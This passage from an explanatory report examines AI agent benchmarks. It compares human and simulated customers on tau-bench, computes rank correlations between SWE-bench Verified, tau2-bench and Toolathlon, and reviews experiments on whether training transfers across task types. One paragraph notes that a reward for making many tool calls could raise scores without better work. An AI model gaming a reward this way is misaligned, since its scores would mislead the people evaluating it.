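These differences affect the score. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. Its score was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models struggled to follow the instructions.

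### Which tasks and which customers

*Lost in Simulation* reports a more mixed result from 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

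The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on tasks it had never passed with the simulated customer, and in only 39.0% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time with the simulated customer. The paper concludes that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

Some of this would have happened even if people and models did not differ. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times would therefore tend to go better when run again. Repeating the simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

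The study's comparison of different groups of people doesn't have this problem. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a test with one simulated customer can't reveal. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over it was almost 19 points, although one of the two groups had only 22 people that age.

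### Whether people are the better test

People playing customers differ from real customers, either through error or motivation. *Lost in Simulation* reviews 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributes 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of those with a simulated customer. A participant can easily overlook an item on a stranger's list of wishes, whereas a customer returning a real parcel knows what they want. Real customers may also be less patient, because their own money is at stake.

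Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which the participant played the part badly. This reduces careless mistakes but may also remove some realistically difficult customers.

The participants often disagreed with the grader. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. This shows that a tau-bench score is a poor measure of customer satisfaction. The grader may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer can't see the database and may not notice a refund to the wrong card. The study also used the original tasks, so faulty answer keys may explain some of the disagreement.

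Simulated customers make it easier to run every task many times, as pass^k requires, and to give every agent the same kind of customer. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people to test one agent three times per task. They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks, to check that the main conclusions still hold.

Neither study can show whether people would rank agents differently, because each tested only one agent with people. Replacing one simulated customer with another usually changes agents' scores more than their ranking. Replacing a simulated customer with a person may have the same effect, but that needs testing.

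Making the simulated customer more realistic is also difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. A narrower instruction to limit politeness worked better in *Lost in Simulation*, bringing the results closer to those of some groups of people.

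### Office workflows and data science

The maintainers' reviews and the customer conversations are not evidence about Toolathlon or DS-1000, whose tasks and graders are different. The productivity studies don't provide that evidence either. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, because generative AI is most advanced in that field.

A comparable study of Toolathlon would give the finished work to the people who would normally receive it. A lecturer might accept a set of marks that the checking script would fail for one omission, or reject a correct set because the agent emailed students without permission. A comparable study of DS-1000 would have to follow analysts through a whole project. Lai and colleagues checked the grader by hand and found that it was usually right about whether a snippet worked, but an analyst also has to decide what to calculate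 and whether the result makes sense.

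## Whether gains on one benchmark carry over to the others

The comparisons with real work cover SWE-bench Verified and tau-bench but not Toolathlon or DS-1000. People often fill a gap like this by assuming that a model that does well on one benchmark will do well on another. That assumption can mean two different things:

- correlation: the models that lead on one benchmark also lead on the others;
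- transfer: training a model on one kind of task also raises its scores on other kinds.

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate even when training for one does not improve the other. Suppose every developer trains its models separately on software repair and on customer service, and the richest developers do more of both. Their models will lead on both SWE-bench Verified and tau-bench.

For anyone who wants an agent for unusual work that developers haven't trained it to do, a high SWE-bench score is some reason for optimism only if skills transfer from one kind of task to another.

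### Six models on three of the benchmarks

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares six models on SWE-bench Verified, tau2-bench and Toolathlon. It also includes LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. LiveCodeBench is the closest benchmark in the comparison to DS-1000, though it doesn't test data science.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | tau2-bench | Toolathlon | LiveCodeBench |
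|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 77.2% | 84.7% | 38.6% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 85.4% | 36.4% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 74.9% | 80.2% | 29.0% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1% | 80.3% | 35.2% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 74.3% | 17.6% | 82.6% |
| MiniMax M2 | 69.4% | 76.9% | 16.0% | 83.0% |

The Toolathlon scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are the ones that Li and colleagues published.

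A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon put the six models in almost the same order. Only GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 swap third and fourth place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The same calculation for every pair gives:

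| | tau2-bench | Toolathlon | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| tau2-bench | | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Toolathlon | | | 0.03 |

The three agent benchmarks rank models in much the same order, although one tests programming, another customer service and the third office work. LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified both test programming, but their rankings hardly match. On these figures, a model's rank depends more on whether the benchmark tests it as an agent than on the subject of the work.

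But the low correlations for LiveCodeBench depend on a single model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet comes first on SWE-bench Verified and last on LiveCodeBench. Without it, the correlation between the two benchmarks rises from 0.09 to 0.90. Claude's last place on LiveCodeBench is probably not a fluke, because it is also rated only 1480 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, compared with 2537 for GPT-5. Still, one unusual model out of six does not establish a general rule.

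Even where two benchmarks rank models in the same order, the gaps between the models differ. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking are 1.8 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scores twice as high on Toolathlon. A buyer who chose between them on their SWE-bench Verified scores wouldn't know how much they differ at office work. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are practically tied on tau2-bench but 6.2 points apart on Toolathlon. The six models span 7.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 22.6 on Toolathlon.

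The scores also come from different set-ups. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI left out 23 tasks when it tested GPT-5, and DeepSeek used its own scaffold. In other scaffolds, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 72% and 74%, which would still put it fourth. On tau2-bench, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both the agent and the simulated customer, and the choice of model for the customer can change a score by many points.

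### How time and a narrow range distort a correlation

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the six models rank in such a similar order on SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and only six of those give a correlation of 0.94 or more.

The 0.94 correlation between SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon scores is sensitive to small changes in the data. Models ranked next to each other on SWE-bench Verified differ by only 1.0 to 1.9 points, or five to ten tasks. If GPT-5 had solved seven more tasks and overtaken Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation would have fallen to 0.83. Adding Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's scaffold and 29.9% on Toolathlon, lowers it from 0.94 to 0.89.

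This problem gets worse as scores approach the top of a benchmark. The leading models on SWE-bench Verified now score so close together that their order is nearly random, so it couldn't correlate strongly with their order on any other benchmark, even if both benchmarks depended on the same skills.

A long time span has the opposite effect. Newer models beat older ones on almost every benchmark, so a comparison that mixes generations will show a high correlation even if the benchmarks disagree about models of the same age. Suppose three models from 2026 all beat three from 2023 on two tests, but within each generation the tests rank the models in exactly opposite orders:

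| | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 models | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2023 models | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |

The overall correlation between benchmark scores is 0.54, but the benchmarks never rank two models of the same generation in the same order. The correlation is therefore no help in choosing between current models.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for each pair, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories, though a later passage on the same page swaps these two figures. Epoch AI itself warns about these correlations. One of its data sources runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models the same way.

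The six models in DeepSeek's comparison all date from the second half of 2025, so differences in release date can't explain much of the correlation between their scores on different benchmarks. But the three that lead on SWE-bench Verified come from large American companies and the other three from Chinese ones. Differences in resources between the two groups could explain a good part of the correlation.

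### One general factor and a smaller agentic one

Researchers can also estimate how many separate abilities are needed to explain scores across many benchmarks, as psychologists did with human intelligence tests. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has. Krakauer applies the same idea to AI, with 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

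The usual method is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If all the benchmarks measured one ability, the first sum would capture nearly all the variation except noise.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component captures about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Every benchmark listed has a positive and fairly similar weight in that component. The weight is 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a science test. A model that is better at answering science questions therefore tends to be better at repairing software.

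The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to agent benchmarks, including The Agent Company (tasks in a simulated workplace) and OSWorld (operating a computer). It gives negative weight to two vision benchmarks and to the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and GPT-5 scores lowest, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

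DeepSeek's comparison fits this pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet leads on SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon, the two agent benchmarks with the clearest right answers, but does badly in programming contests. GPT-5 does well in the contests but trails on both benchmarks.

Most models have no score on most benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. The number of factors found also depends on which tests and models researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two analyses from 2023. One found a single general factor, and the other found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

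Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why a general factor exists. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so even a perfect analysis of them wouldn't show which explanation is right. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

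### Why a new release can't show transfer

When a developer releases a model that does better on several benchmarks at once, it can look as if progress in one area has spread to the others. But developers train on many kinds of task at the same time. DeepSeek's report lists the agent tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely:

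| Kind of task | Number | What the model works with |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real web search |
| Code | 24,667 | Real software projects |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | A notebook for problems in mathematics, logic and data science |
| General agent | 4,417 | Artificial databases and tools |

The code tasks closely resemble SWE-bench, because DeepSeek built them from GitHub issues and pull requests and checked them with tests in much the same way. The general tasks resemble tau-bench and Toolathlon because the agent has to use a set of tools. The code interpreter tasks include data science, which is the subject of DS-1000.

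DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 35.2% on Toolathlon, up from 20.1% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Unlike the earlier model, it had been trained on general agent tasks and trained to keep its reasoning between tool calls. The two scores don't show whether better programming ability also contributed to the gain.

DeepSeek claims a different kind of generalisation. During reinforcement learning, its model wasn't trained on the environments or tools in the tool-use benchmarks, so it must have applied its skills to unfamiliar tools. That is useful, but a smaller step than going from repairing software to serving customers.

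### Training on code and search alone

To find out whether one kind of training helps with another, researchers have to train a model on the first and test it on the second. DeepSeek's report includes an experiment of this kind. It compares three models on tau2-bench and on two benchmarks of agents that use MCP servers, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark:

- a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 before reinforcement learning;
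- the same version after reinforcement learning on the general agent tasks only;
- DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning used only code and search.

The general tasks produced substantial gains on all three benchmarks. Training on code and search did not improve the results.

This is the most direct evidence that skill at repairing software doesn't automatically carry over to customer service. It isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is an earlier release and may differ from the other two models in more than its training tasks. The experiment also didn't include Toolathlon, and the results appear in a graph without a table of scores.

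A language model created the general tasks. It filled a database, wrote tools for reading it, and then proposed a task together with one program that solved the task and another that checked the answer. It made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

In one example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total and have ratings of at least 4.0. Different limits apply if the hotel is cheaper. A plan that meets all these conditions is easy to check but hard to find. An airline's policy on refunds and baggage is also full of conditional rules, which may be why the training helped on tau2-bench.

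But an earlier paper from Meta, *SWE-RL* (2025), found evidence that gains can carry over. It trained a Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning on the history of open-source software, rewarding patches that resembled the developers' own. The model improved on five kinds of task outside its training: writing functions, using libraries, reasoning about code, mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning, got worse on average.

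The two results are compatible. The tasks on which performance improved in Meta's experiment mostly require reasoning about code or numbers, and none involves questioning a customer or moving data between applications. Software training may improve general reasoning without teaching an agent how to hold a conversation or follow a policy.

### Training on customer service

The remaining evidence about tau-bench and Toolathlon comes mainly from Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers. It has an interest in showing that such tasks have wide benefits, and no other group appears to have repeated its experiments.

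*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated company that sells computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and warranties, which agents reach through 23 tools. In a typical task, the agent must check whether the parts in a customer's order fit together, recommend a replacement and work out the new price. Another language model grades the answer against a list of specific requirements.

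The researchers trained GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, by reinforcement learning on these tasks:

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same company | 25.4% | 36.8% | +11.4 |
| tau2-bench retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon, pass@1 | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |
| Toolathlon, pass@3 | 29.6% | 35.2% | +5.6 |
| Toolathlon, pass^3 | 9.3% | 17.6% | +8.3 |

The tau2-bench gain is transfer between similar tasks, from one shop's customer service to another's. Toolathlon differs more from the training tasks, because it includes marking homework and managing computer clusters. After training, the model solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10, and took 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9. It may have learned to keep working and to check its results, which would help because stopping too early is one of the most common failures on Toolathlon.

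The untrained model's figures are identical to those Li and colleagues published for GLM-4.6, down to the average number of turns, so the researchers appear to have taken them from that paper instead of running the model again. Differences between the two set-ups could account for part of the 6.8 points. Such differences can change a score by several points. In a later Surge AI experiment, the researchers ran the same untrained model themselves on a coding benchmark and it scored 26.5%, compared with 31.0% on the public leaderboard, even though the scaffold was the same.

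After training, GLM-4.6 solved 30.3% of runs on 11 e-commerce tasks, the same share Li and colleagues had reported for the untrained model in their own e-commerce category, which also seems to contain 11 tasks. If these are the same tasks, training on an online shop produced no gain on the topic most like it. That would support the researchers' view that the model learned general working habits rather than facts about retail, although 33 runs are too few to rule out a modest gain.

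### Training on office work

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, files and web searches, none of them about software engineering.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
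| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| tau2-bench (four domains) | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

The gain on SWE-bench Pro is the most striking because the model's training included nothing like it. With 731 tasks, the standard error of the gain is about 2.2 points, so a 5.8-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on tau2-bench is less certain. That benchmark's four domains together have about 375 tasks, which gives a standard error of roughly 3.6 points for a single run of each model.

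Toolathlon is not a fully independent test here. Its design inspired the training tasks, which reuse some of its MCP servers, and the researchers considered Toolathlon scores when choosing which models to use. They did keep the benchmark's tasks and grading scripts out of training.

The training method makes the SWE-bench Pro gain harder to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 was probably trained heavily on software, and the model may have picked up habits from that training by imitating it. If so, some of the apparent transfer from office work to programming would actually come from Kimi K2.6's software training. The researchers say their experiment can't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning.

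The reward also encouraged effort directly. A run that met fewer than half of a task's requirements could still earn up to 0.40 out of 1 for making at least six tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. An agent trained this way will give up less often, which could raise its scores on many benchmarks without making it better at the work.

But the trained model's behaviour on SWE-bench Pro also changed in ways it wasn't rewarded for. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and its patches added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

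Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, offer an explanation based on the same trained model. They argue that long tasks of any kind require an agent to choose the right next goal, keep an accurate picture of the situation, remember the overall requirements while fixing details, and check that the work is finished. Two pairs of runs illustrate the last of these:

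- In a library task, the untrained model made a partial list of 44 books, read its own list back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.
- In a programming task that moved code from one place to another, the untrained model checked only that the new functions were available. The trained model also searched for places that still used the old ones.

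These examples show that the same habit can help in both kinds of work, but not that the office tasks taught it. Ritchie and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis. They also chose most of the examples from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, where they were bound to find better behaviour.

Training on the same 363 tasks a second time didn't improve the results, and a third time made them worse. The model was probably adapting to those particular tasks.

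*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better outside their training domain when the training environment showed them more information and required longer plans. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, had both features. Agents trained on ALFWorld, which simulates realistic household tasks, did worst. How realistic a training task is may therefore matter less than how demanding it is. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that the study covered only four environments and directly varied only the amount of information, so the link between longer plans and better generalization is only a correlation.

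### Transfer between kinds of programming

Transfer is uncertain even within programming. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, on successful runs by stronger models. Three of the training sets consist of fixing issues in software projects, as in SWE-bench. The paper's own set, also called Hybrid-Gym, has no issue fixing, and its tasks include finding a function from a description, finding the code behind an issue and rewriting a missing function.

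| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | Writing tests | Building a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym (issue fixing) | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym (issue fixing) | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith (issue fixing) | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Training on two of the three issue-fixing sets multiplied the model's SWE-bench Verified score by three to five but made it worse at writing tests, a closely related skill. The sets differ in size, from 491 runs in SWE-Gym to 5,016 in SWE-smith, so the table doesn't show which kind of task improves the model most per example.

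Hybrid-Gym raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 25.4 points without training the model on any examples of fixing issues. Much of this gain probably comes from learning to operate the scaffold. After training, the share of runs in which the model repeated the same action at least three times in a row fell from 29% to 2%. Its success rate at finding the right file rose from 46% to 75%.

Whether gains carry over depends partly on the form of the training work. In one Hybrid-Gym task, the agent finds a function and writes its plan into the file as a comment. When Xie and colleagues had the agent put the plan in a message instead, so that it never edited a file, most of the benefit for SWE-bench disappeared. But training on the same 12 projects that SWE-bench uses helped no more than training on other projects.

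Current models can already edit files and avoid loops, so they have less to gain this way. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,000 software-project tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if a software change broke anything that had worked before.

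The model improved on all six coding benchmarks in the study. On SWE-bench Pro, the closest to SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant on its own. It gained 12.4 points on DeepSWE, where the tasks involve building larger features. On SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building whole systems, it solved five of the 20 tasks instead of one. The overall improvement across the separate sets of tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

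Before training, the model's median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. In one task with 20 listed requirements, the model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 checks failed. The trained model passed them all. Toolathlon also requires completing every item on a list, but the study didn't test customer service or work across applications, so it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to those tasks.

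### What these studies show about DS-1000

None of these training experiments tested DS-1000. The closest evidence comes from similar tasks and covers only programming.

SWE-RL offers mild evidence that training on software repair helps with short code, because its model also improved at writing functions and using libraries. The evidence is against transfer in the other direction. Xie and colleagues trained a model on LiveCodeBench problems, which they placed in an otherwise empty project so that the agent worked in the usual scaffold. This did not prepare the model well for SWE-bench, and even training on writing documentation for functions in real projects worked better. In an empty project, the agent never has to find the relevant code. The researchers tested on 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks, so they could have missed a small benefit.

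DS-1000 also gives the model the relevant code, so practising its problems would probably teach an agent little about exploring a large project. But it tests knowledge of NumPy, Pandas and similar libraries more than LiveCodeBench does, and that knowledge could help with office tasks that involve tables of data.

Evidence on correlation is just as thin. Three models have published scores both on the DS-1000 problems in AstaBench, in the same simple loop, and on the original Toolathlon tasks:

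| Model | DS-1000 in AstaBench | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 48.8% |

Both newer models beat GPT-5 on each test, as one would expect of newer models. Which of the two scores higher depends on the test, but they are only about a point apart on DS-1000, so the change in order isn't meaningful.

### An experiment that would settle the question

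The next table sets out which combinations of training and testing these studies cover. A dash means that none of them tested the combination.

| Trained on | DS-1000 | SWE-bench | tau2-bench | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding problems | – | Not effective (Verified, 50 easy tasks) | – | – |
| Software repair | – | +13.6 to +33.2 points (Verified) | No gain (training included search) | – |
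| Customer service | – | – | +7.4 points (retail) | +6.8 points |
| Office work | – | +5.8 points (Pro) | +5.3 points | +9.6 points |

The rows use different models and training methods, so their numbers aren't comparable. A weak model can gain 30 points from learning to use its tools properly, while a strong one may gain five from the same amount of practice.

A better experiment would train four copies of one open model, each on a different kind of task (data science snippets, software repair, customer service under a policy, or work across several applications), and test each copy on all four benchmarks. A fifth copy would practise simple tool calls that require little thought. If that copy improved as much as the others, the apparent transfer would come from learning to use tools rather than from any deeper skill.

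The researchers should give every copy the same amount of training, by the same method and without examples from a stronger model. They would then test all five copies and the untrained model on all four benchmarks, using corrected tasks, the same scaffold and the same simulated customer. They would need to run the untrained model themselves instead of relying on published scores.

Repeated runs are essential, especially on Toolathlon, where rerunning Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the 108 tasks typically moves the score by about three points. If other models vary by a similar amount, the difference between two models with five runs each would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is small enough to detect a five-point gain. The researchers would also have to repeat the training, because two training runs on the same tasks can produce different models. Mehta and colleagues trained their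 office-work model only once.

The experiment would be expensive, since three repetitions would mean training 15 models. But even the first two copies would be informative, because nobody has yet published Toolathlon scores for a model before and after training on software repair alone, or DS-1000 scores before and after training on any of the other three kinds of work.
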